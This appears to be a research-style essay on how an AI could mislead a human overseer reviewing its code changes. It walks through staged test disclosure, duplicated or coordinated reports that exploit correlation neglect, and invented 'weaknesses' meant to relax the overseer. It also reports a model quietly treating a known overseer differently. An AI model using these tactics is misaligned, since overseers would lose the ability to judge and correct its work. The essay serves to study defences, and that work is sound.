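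The overseer whose α is 0.5 moves only halfway to the probability that the evidence justifies. The AI's best single test gets 43 changes approved and shows that the other 57 are unsafe, but this overseer still gives each of those 57 a 15% chance of being safe, when it should be 0%. So the AI runs a second test that would pass every safe change and passes about 3% of unsafe ones. To an overseer starting at 15%, a pass seems to justify 85%, and moving halfway there brings them to 50%, which is enough for approval. About two more changes are approved this way, and both are unsafe, because the first test had already identified every safe change.

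The AI can keep sending evidence in stages, and Azrieli and Das prove that a persuader who wants one of two decisions always gains from doing so with this kind of listener. The gain is limited because, when a change is unsafe, true evidence can't on average raise the overseer's belief that it is safe. By the reasoning Azrieli and Das apply to a courtroom example, the AI here could get at most 72 approvals per 100 changes, however many tests it ran. Those 72 would include 42 unsafe changes, though nobody has shown that the AI could reach this limit.

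The overseer can avoid the problem without learning anything about their own α by asking for every test result at once and discounting only after weighing them all together. Azrieli and Das note that the persuader then gains nothing from the stages. The AI has to disclose how many tests it will run and when it will stop.

### Ten copies of one report

A listener may also make a mistake without knowing it. A common one is correlation neglect, which means treating coordinated messages as independent evidence. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin work out what a persuader can achieve by exploiting this mistake.

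An AI trying to get every change approved can mislead its overseer by repeating evidence. Suppose it runs a test that passes all 30 safe changes and 64 of the 70 unsafe ones, then sends the overseer each result ten times as separate reports. A pass justifies only 32% confidence that a change is safe, since 30 of the 94 passing changes are safe. But an overseer who mistakes the ten reports for ten separate tests reaches 50% confidence and approves all 94 changes, 30 safe and 64 unsafe, for a total of −34.

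The overseer would go back to 32% and reject everything if told, "These ten reports come from one run of one test."

Overseers can double-count evidence without anybody planning it. Someone who reads the test log for the file-access change should reach 45%. If they then read the AI's summary of the same log and treat it as new evidence, they reach 61% and approve. Radiologists may make a similar mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

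Trusting the AI less only partly corrects for double-counting. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), some extra distrust can improve decisions when the AI is weak and its information overlaps heavily with the person's own. The distrust reduces the weight of the double-counted evidence, but the person still counts it twice.

People don't always ignore the overlap between signals. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured this on a scale where 0 means that a person allowed fully for the overlap and 1 means that they ignored it. The median was 0.68, and it was still 0.65 when the stakes were higher and average earnings nearly double, but it fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. So a disclosure that reveals the overlap in a complicated way may not help.

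### Ten reports that mislead in both directions

Repetition pushes the listener in only one direction. A persuader who coordinates the reports more cleverly can make the listener believe one thing when a change is safe and another when it is unsafe.

In Levy and colleagues' example, the persuader wants the listener to be wrong whatever the truth is. Suppose half of all changes are safe, and ten reports each rate the same change "safe" or "unsafe". Each report is right 60% of the time. If the reports were independent, each "safe" would multiply the odds of safety by 1.5 and each "unsafe" would divide them by 1.5. Six "safe" and four "unsafe" ratings would make the odds 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance that the change is safe.

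The persuader coordinates them as follows.

| Reports rating the change "safe" | When this happens | Belief of a listener who counts the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One-third of safe changes | 98% |
| 6 | Two-thirds of unsafe changes | 69% |
| 4 | Two-thirds of safe changes | 31% |
| 0 | One-third of unsafe changes | 2% |

Each report really is 60% accurate. Out of 30 safe changes, all ten reports are right for ten changes and only four are right for each of the other 20, so 180 of the 300 reports are right. But the listener reaches the wrong conclusion about two-thirds of all changes. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe changes, they approve about 17 safe ones and 33 unsafe ones.

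The persuader can mislead the listener more often when there are more reports. With 100 reports that are each about 53% accurate, a similar design leaves the listener at least two-to-one confident in the wrong answer 89% of the time. With 1,000 reports that are each about 51% accurate, this happens 96% of the time. In the first case, the listener expects about 53 of the 100 reports to be right, so they take a split of 53 to 47 as evidence for the majority answer. The persuader can arrange that split in favour of the wrong answer nearly every time, and it maintains each report's accuracy by making every report right in the rare remaining cases.

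Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of reports grows, the persuader can produce any belief it wants in each situation with probability approaching one, which they call full manipulation. An AI with a more ordinary aim, such as getting its own code approved and another system's rejected, could use this just as well. The result describes a worst case, in which the listener ignores all correlation between reports, the persuader commits to its design, and it can send as many reports as it wants.

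Disclosing the accuracy of each report changes nothing, because the listener in the model already knows it. The company could truthfully add who wrote each report and how, and the listener would still count six against four. Only disclosing the joint design helps, meaning how often each combination of reports occurs with a safe change and with an unsafe one. Someone who knows the design in the table is never wrong, because ten or four "safe" reports mean that the change is safe, and six or none mean that it is unsafe. Levy and colleagues point out that a smaller design with three reports would also reveal the truth to anyone who understood it.

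Reports can share mistakes even when nobody has coordinated them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With strongly correlated errors, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases. An overseer who asks several AI reviewers to agree on a change therefore needs to know how often the reviewers fail together.

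### Doing the opposite of what the reports suggest

An overseer who knew that the AI wanted them to be wrong could do fairly well against the design in the table by reversing their reading. If they counted the reports and then decided the opposite, they would be right two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and wrong only when all ten reports agreed.

But an AI that expects this can use a different design, making exactly six of the ten reports right for every change the overseer reviews. Each report is still 60% accurate, and the AI still wants the overseer to be wrong. Now the majority of the reports is always right, so an overseer who reverses it is always wrong. An overseer who sees six "safe" reports out of ten and knows only the AI's goal can't tell which design produced them.

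The AI can also keep the overseer uncertain by choosing between the designs at random. If it uses the design in the table 60% of the time, six "safe" reports are as likely for an unsafe change as for a safe one. Even an overseer who knows these odds is right only 60% of the time.

That is exactly as well as they would do by picking one report in advance and ignoring the other nine. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove a general version in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*. When there are two possible situations and two actions to choose from, and the listener knows how accurate each source is but not how the sources are related, no strategy guarantees a better result than using the best single source. With more than two actions, the listener may do better by using different sources for different parts of the decision.

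This protection makes customers less accurate if the ten reports are in fact independent. Going with the majority (and tossing a coin for ties) would then be right 73% of the time instead of 60%. An honest company can give its customers that higher accuracy by showing that its reports are independent.

Knowing the goal helps the overseer even less against an AI whose goal is always approval and which sends ten copies of each result. The overseer can't work backward from the results to whether the change is safe, because ten passes serve the AI's goal either way. The overseer can reject everything and score 0, which beats −34 but gives up all the safe changes.

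### Which facts about the listener the AI needs to disclose

The persuader doesn't need to disclose most of what it knows about the listener, provided the listener understands the rule that produced the messages. A skier doesn't need to see the resort's records, and an overseer doesn't need the AI's estimate of how sceptical they are. Someone who knows how ten reports were designed together doesn't need to be told that people tend to count them.

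The exception is an error that listeners keep making after it has been explained. Enke's participants knew the selection rule, and many still ignored it. If an overseer is likely to keep treating overlapping reports as independent after reading how they overlap, the AI should disclose the direction and size of the error. The overseer wouldn't learn how far to adjust from a warning that the reports may be correlated, so the AI should say something like "You will probably come away 98% sure, but these reports together justify 60%."

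The AI should also disclose anything it knows about the listener that bears on whether the decision is a good one. Hoffmann and colleagues mention research on firms that know customers' preferences better than the customers do. Suppose the ski resort knows from its records that similar customers who value its family activities at 0.8 beforehand value them at 0.6 after the holiday. Even a wary customer would then estimate 1.2 for an offer worth less. Disclosing the selection rule can't correct this, because the customer is wrong about the merit they did see.

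An error the AI discloses can also become outdated. An overseer who learns that the AI expects them to count the ten reports might start reversing the count, and the AI could respond by making exactly six reports right every time. The disclosure helps only if the AI also commits to how it will produce its later reports.

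## What happens when people are shown the persuader's model of them?

### How much a profile adds at present

If a persuader tailors its messages to what it believes about a listener, showing the listener those beliefs might undo the effect of the tailoring. This would matter more if the effect were large, but in the best evidence so far it is usually small.

Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who ran the e-book experiment, had earlier tested tailoring in debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), they and their colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more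 with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The information did not measurably help human opponents.

The article originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with profile data than without them, but that comparison contained a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the difference at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. GPT-4 with a profile beat human debaters, but the experiment doesn't show how much the profile contributed.

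Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure the effect of tailoring precisely. In one version of their experiments, they gave the AI each person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In others, they trained the AI, or the model that chose among its draft replies, on these data plus nine details such as age and party. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point. The average gain was about 5% of the 8.3 points that a model achieved when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and less than a fifth of the gain from packing in facts.

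Smaller experiments give mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with a mistaken model of its listener can lose influence by using it.

Tailoring might matter more over time. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was came mainly from continued use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information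 and how they felt about seeking advice.

These results may understate how much a persuader gains from knowing its listener. Even without personal data, Hackenburg's AI could read everything the person wrote and respond to it. Two of the models moved people 41% and 52% more in conversation than with a fixed 200-word message. Some of that advantage probably comes from adapting to the person, though conversations also have room for more arguments. The newest models in those experiments date from spring 2025. The AI also had only a few facts about each person, whereas our overseer's AI could learn from hundreds of past approvals and rejections.

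If a profile really does add only 0.43 points, a listener who corrected perfectly for the tailoring would reduce the persuader's effect by only 0.43 points, while the British card reduced it by 6.8 by disclosing the bot's aim and instructions. If answers vary as much as they did in the British experiment, researchers would need about 60,000 participants to detect so small a correction. A better reason to show people the persuader's model of them is that it may describe mistakes they would make with any persuader, such as giving too much weight to a list of passed tests.

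### Reading an AI's beliefs about its user

Some of an AI's information about its user is easy to display. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a language model turned questionnaire answers into a written profile with phrases such as "likes mental challenges", which a company could show to the user. But a chatbot also makes inferences about the user during a conversation without writing them down. Researchers look for these in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict something about the user.

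Yida Chen and colleagues built an early prototype in 2024. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), they trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot from Meta, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These probes were 94–98% accurate when applied after a prompt that asked the model about the user. A separate set of probes, which the researchers used to change the model's estimates, was 91–96% accurate.

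Their dashboard showed these estimates live beside the chat and let people override them, which changed the answers. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct flights if the estimate of their status was high, and only connecting flights if it was low. Nineteen people tried the system. They liked seeing the estimates, used them to expose biased answers and felt more in control. But the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade them, so the study doesn't show whether people who see such estimates are harder to mislead.

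The probes' accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that counts of words and letter sequences in the users' messages, without a language model, predict the same attributes with 91–98% accuracy. For age, gender and status, the probes closed only 11–27% of the gap between the counts' score and the best possible score, and for education they did worse than the counts. The probes might just be detecting stereotyped wording in the training conversations. The Hawaii answers are better evidence that the chatbot has beliefs about its user, because changing the estimate changed what it wrote.

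Researchers have more recently tried to read the beliefs that chatbots form about users in ordinary conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report user models in several open chatbots. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on messages with explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

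In their own method, they first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user in a real conversation, such as whether the user is acting in good faith. They then train two small components together. One compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers, and the other feeds those numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Training continues until the copy gives the same answers as the original. Probes that read the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations.

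The method covers 13 beliefs about the user, several of which a persuader could use more readily than age or gender. They include how much the user trusts AI, how well they tolerate its errors, whether they want the truth or confirmation, and whether they prefer anecdotes or data. These beliefs also affect the model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of them after the researchers shifted its belief about the user's intent from adversarial toward benign.

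Displaying these beliefs separately could mislead people, because some of them are hardly distinct inside the models. The change in activations from a sceptical user to a trusting one pointed in nearly the same direction as the change from hostile to friendly, or from ill-meaning to well-meaning. A dashboard with a separate reading for each would show roughly one belief several times, and a model like this might treat a sceptical overseer much as it treats a hostile user. Overriding one belief also affects others. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, but also 37% of the answers about other attributes. So a user who moves one slider and gets a different answer can't be sure which belief caused the change.

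A fixed list of attributes also leaves out anything nobody thought to include. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce instead trained a decoder that answers open-ended questions about a model's beliefs (*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*). They compared its answers with the assumptions in the model's replies. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro seems to think the user is French. In 73% of cases from real conversations, the decoder's answer about the user's gender matched the one the replies assumed.

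Other tools produce output closer to plain language. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. A system described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread turns activations into text, then tries to rebuild the activations from that text to test how much the text captured.

In principle, an overseer could use such a tool to find out how much weight the AI expects them to give a list of passed tests. That is harder to determine than gender or nationality, and these papers don't test it. Holmov's categories are also too coarse to answer the question. "Sceptical" and "trusting" don't distinguish an overseer who moves half as far as the evidence justifies from one who moves 70% as far, and the previous section's AI would use a different test for each.

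Reading an AI's written reasoning is no substitute for being shown its model of the listener. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave models the names and email addresses of different users. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when they came from ordinary users. Across the main experiments, Claude mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials. This matters for oversight because models often know the names of the people who oversee AI systems.

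### Telling people which data the AI uses

Unlike the dashboard study, the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people. But participants learned less, only that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. The measurements raised the chatbot's persuasiveness ratings by 1.4 points before this disclosure and by only 0.3 points after it.

Because the announcement always came at the midpoint, something else may have caused the drop. Simple fatigue is a less likely cause, because ratings didn't decline steadily. Adjusted for whether the chatbot had the measurements, they averaged 2.84 in the first conversation, 3.24 in the second, 1.96 in the third and 2.12 in the fourth. Participants also argued about a different topic each time, and may have held firmer views on the later ones. Telling a random half of the participants at the start, and the rest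 only after the experiment, would show whether the announcement caused the drop.

Even if the announcement did lower the ratings, it may not have made people harder to persuade. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the measurements, and in 12 of 46 when it didn't. This gap did not reliably shrink after the announcement. The average extra movement was 0.57 points, which as a share of the scale is over 20 times the gain from tailoring in Hackenburg's experiments. An effect that large, found in only 24 people, may well be smaller in a bigger study.

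The announcement that the chatbot could read people's heart rate also left out what mattered most, its instruction to guess their state and choose a tone to suit. In a preliminary test, judges compared replies written with and without the measurements, and with and without an instruction to adapt to them. They noticed emotional adaptation 99.6% of the time when the model had both, 15% when it had only the instruction, and 3% when it had only the measurements. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

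The chatbot produced labels for the state it inferred and the tone it chose, so participants could have learned more. Wei and colleagues advise against simply showing people an uncertain guess about their state. Their caution is reasonable, since people may mistake a guess for a measurement. But a wrong guess shapes the message as much as a right one. If the chatbot infers that you are anxious and writes to reassure you, you need to know that to interpret the message, particularly if you aren't anxious.

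### Labels on targeted advertisements

Political advertisers were tailoring messages long before chatbots were. *To see, or not to see?* (Jansen, 2024) reports four experiments with labels telling people that a political advertisement was aimed at them. In an experiment with Facebook posts, the label made no difference to how people saw the message or its source, and most participants couldn't remember the label. An interactive label was no better than an ordinary sponsorship label at helping people recognise the targeting.

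In another experiment, a label modelled on Instagram's misinformation warnings from the COVID-19 pandemic helped people recognise that the advertisement was aimed at them. They then saw more benefits in the targeting but were no more worried about their privacy, so a label can make tailoring more welcome. In an eye-tracking experiment, people who paid more attention to the label thought more critically about the message, but they also looked more at the advertisement.

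In one of the experiments, people who realised that the advertisement was targeted resisted it more and thought less of the politician. The British participants who saw the full card reacted similarly, and in both cases it is unclear whether they corrected by the right amount. The label gave people in the experiment no way to tell, because an advertisement's claims can be equally well supported whether one person or a million see it.

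In 2021 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues instead prompted people to think about their own personality. In two experiments with 828 participants, people tried to identify which advertisements suited their own degree of extraversion, meaning how outgoing they are. Those who first filled in a short questionnaire about the trait were up to 26 percentage points more accurate, even if they didn't get a score afterwards. People who only read a description of the trait did not improve. Thinking about their own extraversion seems to have helped more than learning what advertisers look for.

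If an AI told people that it had written a message for someone outgoing, they wouldn't have to work that out themselves. However, the experiments measured whether people could identify the advertisements targeted at them, and someone who recognises that an advertisement suits them may like it more. Lorenz-Spreen's questionnaire also worked by reminding people of what they already knew about their own extraversion, and it's much less clear that people know how they misjudge evidence.

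EU Regulation 2024/900 covers political advertising, and most of its rules have applied since October 2025. Advertisers who use personal data to target people online must say so on the advertisement and provide a notice describing the groups they targeted, the kinds of personal data they used, their reasons for including or excluding people, and whether they used AI in the targeting. They need people's explicit consent to use the data, and they may not profile people using sensitive information such as religion, health or political opinions.

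The notice could reveal part of what an advertiser has inferred. If a party aims an advertisement at people it predicts are worried about crime, it should have to disclose that. But the notice describes a group and explains why its members saw the advertisement. It doesn't have to show how the party worded the same proposal for anybody else. This kind of notice is also poorly designed to capture tailoring by a chatbot that talks to everyone, because the chatbot adapts its argument to each person after the audience has been chosen.

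### The disclosure that researchers haven't tested

These studies gave people quite different information, and only some of them measured persuasion.

| Study | What people learned | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen's labels | That someone had aimed the message at them | Recognition, attention, and views of the message and its source |
| Headset experiment | Which data the chatbot could read | Rated persuasiveness and change of opinion |
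| Lorenz-Spreen's questionnaire | Where they stood on a trait that advertisers might target | Whether they spotted advertisements that suited them |
| Chen's dashboard | What the chatbot had inferred about them | How people used the dashboard and what they thought of it |

None of these experiments showed people what a persuader had inferred about them, explained how that changed the message, and then measured whether their beliefs became more accurate. Chen's dashboard comes closest to doing the first two, because users could override an estimate and see what the chatbot would have told someone else. But they had to think of doing this themselves, and the chatbot had no incentive to mislead them.

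Knowing how the AI changed its message can help the overseer more than knowing what the AI inferred about them. Suppose that for changes like the file-access one, the AI has a code reviewer's note as well as a report of 40 passed tests. Of the 60 changes with such a test report, 27 are safe and 33 are unsafe. The reviewer expresses doubts in the notes on 9 of the safe changes and 22 of the unsafe ones. The AI expects this overseer to be satisfied with a list of tests, so it always leaves the notes out.

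If the AI discloses only that the overseer gives test reports nearly three times too much weight, the overseer can correct their estimate of the chance that a change is safe to 45% and reject all 60 changes, scoring 0. If it adds, "So I left out the reviewer's note," the overseer can ask to see the note. A change is 29% likely to be safe when the note raises doubts (9 of 31) and 62% likely when it doesn't (18 of 29). The overseer then approves the 29 changes whose notes raise no doubts, 18 safe and 11 unsafe, and scores +7.

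An AI could make this easier by also showing the message it would have written for someone it knew nothing about. The overseer could then see what the AI had added or left out for them in particular. But the comparison only reveals tailoring. If the AI leaves the note out for everyone, it will be missing from both messages, and the overseer still won't know it exists.

Choi and colleagues suggest that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. An experiment could test whether informed people also judge better. Since age and party affiliation seem to add so little, the profile should include something that clearly leads people to judge badly. Enke's number task from the previous section would work well, because most participants either fully accounted for the numbers they couldn't see or ignored them completely, and a few practice rounds would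 show which of these each person does.

An AI would then choose which numbers to show, aiming to push the estimates up. One group would get no disclosure. A second would learn that the AI had used their practice answers. A third would also read what it had concluded from them, for example, "You ignore the numbers you can't see." A fourth would also read how the AI had used that conclusion: "So I showed you mostly high numbers, and your estimate will probably be about 20 too high." Because the task has a correct answer, the researchers could measure how much of the 20-point error each group corrected. They could also include people who already allow for the missing numbers, to see whether a general warning makes them overcorrect.

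## Can people tell whether a description of their own weaknesses is true?

In Enke's number task, a few practice rounds could prove to people that they ignore the numbers they can't see. A disclosed listener model will usually come without such proof. Suppose our overseer reads, "You approve more readily after three accurate reports in a row." The overseer could think back over the past month and still not know whether this is true.

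The overseer might dismiss a true description because it is unflattering, or accept a false one because it sounds plausible. A dishonest AI can also use false descriptions to influence people, since people who think they make a certain mistake will change their decisions to avoid it.

### How well people know what influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

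In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the related answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Even when asked directly, only about a third thought the word pairs had probably affected them.

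People also thought they had been influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and left a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

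Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe what caused their choices, and instead judge which causes sound plausible. An overseer who is told that they trust an AI more after several accurate reports may well accept this whether or not it is true, because it sounds plausible. The same overseer might deny being more likely to approve the last proposal on the page, even if it were true, because it sounds silly.

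A plausible false cause can also hide the real one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Maier in which people had to hold two hanging cords at once. Seeing one of the cords swing was a useful hint. Some people first saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who cite the stockings study against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that the pair on the right looked best and not know why. But the overseer needs to know why they approved a change, so the objection doesn't help them much.

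### What friends and computers can see

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings of each person by four friends and up to four strangers. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), people judged their own anxiety and sadness better than others did, but others were often better at judging outward behaviour.

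People also judged themselves inaccurately on very desirable or undesirable qualities, such as intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that these self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low. Their friends often rated them more generously, but still gave the more intelligent people higher ratings.

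Other people can see which proposals a reviewer approves, and few reviewers want to be easy to persuade. So a colleague, or an AI that has seen hundreds of the reviewer's decisions, may know better than the reviewer how easily the reviewer is persuaded. Vazire didn't study this weakness, though.

Computers can judge some traits about as well as friends can. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Predictions based on the volunteers' Facebook Likes correlated at 0.56 with their answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgments. If scores follow a bell curve, a computer this accurate would put about 69 people in 100 on the correct side of the average for a trait, compared with about 66 for friends and 50 for a coin toss.

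These correlations can't show that the computer judged people more accurately than they judged themselves, because the people's own answers were the standard. Youyou and colleagues found separate evidence for this when the computer's judgments predicted some outcomes, in areas such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, better than people's own personality scores did.

An overseer therefore shouldn't dismiss an AI's description merely because it feels wrong. But a correlation of 0.56 still means that the descriptions are inaccurate for many people, so the overseer shouldn't accept one merely because a computer produced it.

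### Dismissing a true weakness

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Thirty students in the next year's class also rated themselves less biased than their classmates, at 5.05 against 5.85.

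In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Some of the other 60 were surely right, but if about half of the 91 really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

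For some faults, the students did not claim to do better than their classmates. They did not say they were less likely to procrastinate, fear public speaking or underestimate how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit these faults because they notice them, at the time or once the deadline has passed. Overseers might similarly admit that they approve too readily if they could see which of their approvals had turned out badly.

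People also resist bad news about themselves in other settings. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people predictions about their own investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Those who received unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale than those who received favourable ones. All the predictions were made up, so the difference can't reflect the quality of the evidence.

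### Accepting an invented one

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his 39 students a personality questionnaire. A week later he gave each of them a profile with their name on it. The profiles were all identical, and he had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports that 34 of the 39 students rated the profile 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves, and 38 students agreed that they sometimes seriously doubt whether they have made the right decision.

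This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the many replications and argues that people accept such statements because the statements are true of them. Almost everyone doubts their decisions sometimes. The students' mistake was to think the profile was specific to them. Several studies in the review found that people rate a profile as more accurate if they think somebody wrote it specifically for them, and most found that people prefer flattering profiles.

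More recent participants have been less impressed. In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020) gave 473 adults a similar profile and found an average acceptance of only 4.18 out of 7. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning accepted it less. Lee and colleagues found more belief, with a baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7 for favourable predictions from the supposed AI. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test scored about the same as the AI.

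A description can also be specific and false. Dickson and Kelly say that people can often spot this, though in one study students accepted specific, inaccurate statements to some extent. Spotting it is probably harder when people can't easily check the description. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reviews experiments in which researchers gave people false information about their own childhoods. The false information significantly raised belief in the invented event in 13 of 15 sets of data, although usually only a minority clearly came to believe it (the share ranged from 18% to 53%).

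The claim about three accurate reports falls between a horoscope and an invented childhood event. It is specific, but it sounds like something most reviewers do, and they can't refute it by introspection. An AI that wants approvals could invent a more useful weakness: "After I make one mistake, you are too strict for the rest of the morning." Overseers who believed this would relax just after a mistake, when they have good reason to be careful. The claim is also mildly flattering, since the fault it describes is being too conscientious.

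An AI could benefit from telling its overseer about a false weakness even if this makes the overseer stricter. An overseer who guards against runs of accurate reports may feel safe at other times, and the AI can submit its worst change then. The warning also looks honest because it seems to make the AI's changes less likely to be approved. Forer's students similarly extended their trust to the questionnaire, which 38 of the 39 rated 4 or 5 out of 5. One student who accepted only five statements and rated the profile 2 still gave the questionnaire a 4.

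### Checking the description against past decisions

Overseers can test a claim about what they do without introspection, by checking written records of their past behavior rather than relying on memory. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students changed their opinions after writing essays against their own views, then reported that they had held the new opinions a week earlier. Forer later asked 32 of his students to recall their ratings of the profile. Sixteen had given it a 5, but only eight remembered doing so.

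Suppose the company keeps a log of 400 decisions from an easier set of proposals, half of them safe. The overseer approved 65 of the 100 changes that followed three reports in a row that had turned out accurate, and 135 of the other 300. These approval rates, 65% and 45%, seem to confirm the AI's claim.

But accurate reports may come in runs because simple changes come in runs, and simple changes deserve more approvals. So someone who hasn't read the AI's messages should grade each change for risk. The table shows two overseers with the same totals.

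| Overseer | Risk of the change | Approved after three accurate reports | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't have the habit | Lower | 60 of 80 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Doesn't have the habit | Higher | 5 of 20 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| Has the habit | Lower | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Has the habit | Higher | 25 of 50 (50%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

At equal risk, the overseer with the habit has a gap of 20 points and the other has none. With 400 decisions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 30 points. With 40 decisions, the margin would be over 30 points, and the check would be nearly useless.

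A real gap may not be a weakness, because a run of accurate reports is some evidence that the AI is reliable. To tell whether it is one, the overseer needs to know how the approved changes turned out. Suppose one in five approvals at other times were unsafe (27 of 135). After accurate runs, an overseer with the habit approved 65 changes, when their usual rates would have given 45. If 26 of the 65 were unsafe, the usual 45 approvals would include about 9 of them, leaving 17 among the 20 additional approvals. Those 20 approvals would score −14 under the earlier scoring rule.

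If only 13 of the 65 approved changes were unsafe, the additional approvals were as safe as the rest, and the AI has described a sensible habit as a fault. An overseer who believed the AI and went back to 45 approvals would reject about 16 safe changes to avoid 4 unsafe ones, losing 12 points. So an overseer can lose about as many points by believing a false description as by dismissing a true one.

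Records can also test the AI's earlier claim that the overseer gives a list of passed tests nearly three times the weight it deserves, provided the overseer wrote down how likely each change was to be safe. If they wrote 70% for all 60 changes that came with the report of 40 passed tests, about 42 of them should have been safe. Only 27 were, which is too large a shortfall to be bad luck.

The AI's claim about the overseer's habits should be tested on decisions the AI hasn't seen. If it searched old records for 100 habits the overseer doesn't have, about five would show up by chance at the usual 95% standard, and it could disclose whichever suited it. The company could hold back half the log, or have the AI write down its prediction and show it to the overseer only after the next 400 decisions, so that the prediction doesn't influence them.

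The prediction should be about approval rates, because a test that counted correct guesses about individual decisions would miss a real 20-point gap. For the overseer with the habit, guessing that they approve every lower-risk change and reject every higher-risk one would be right 65% of the time. Knowing about the habit would not raise that figure, because the habit never makes the opposite guess more likely to be right.

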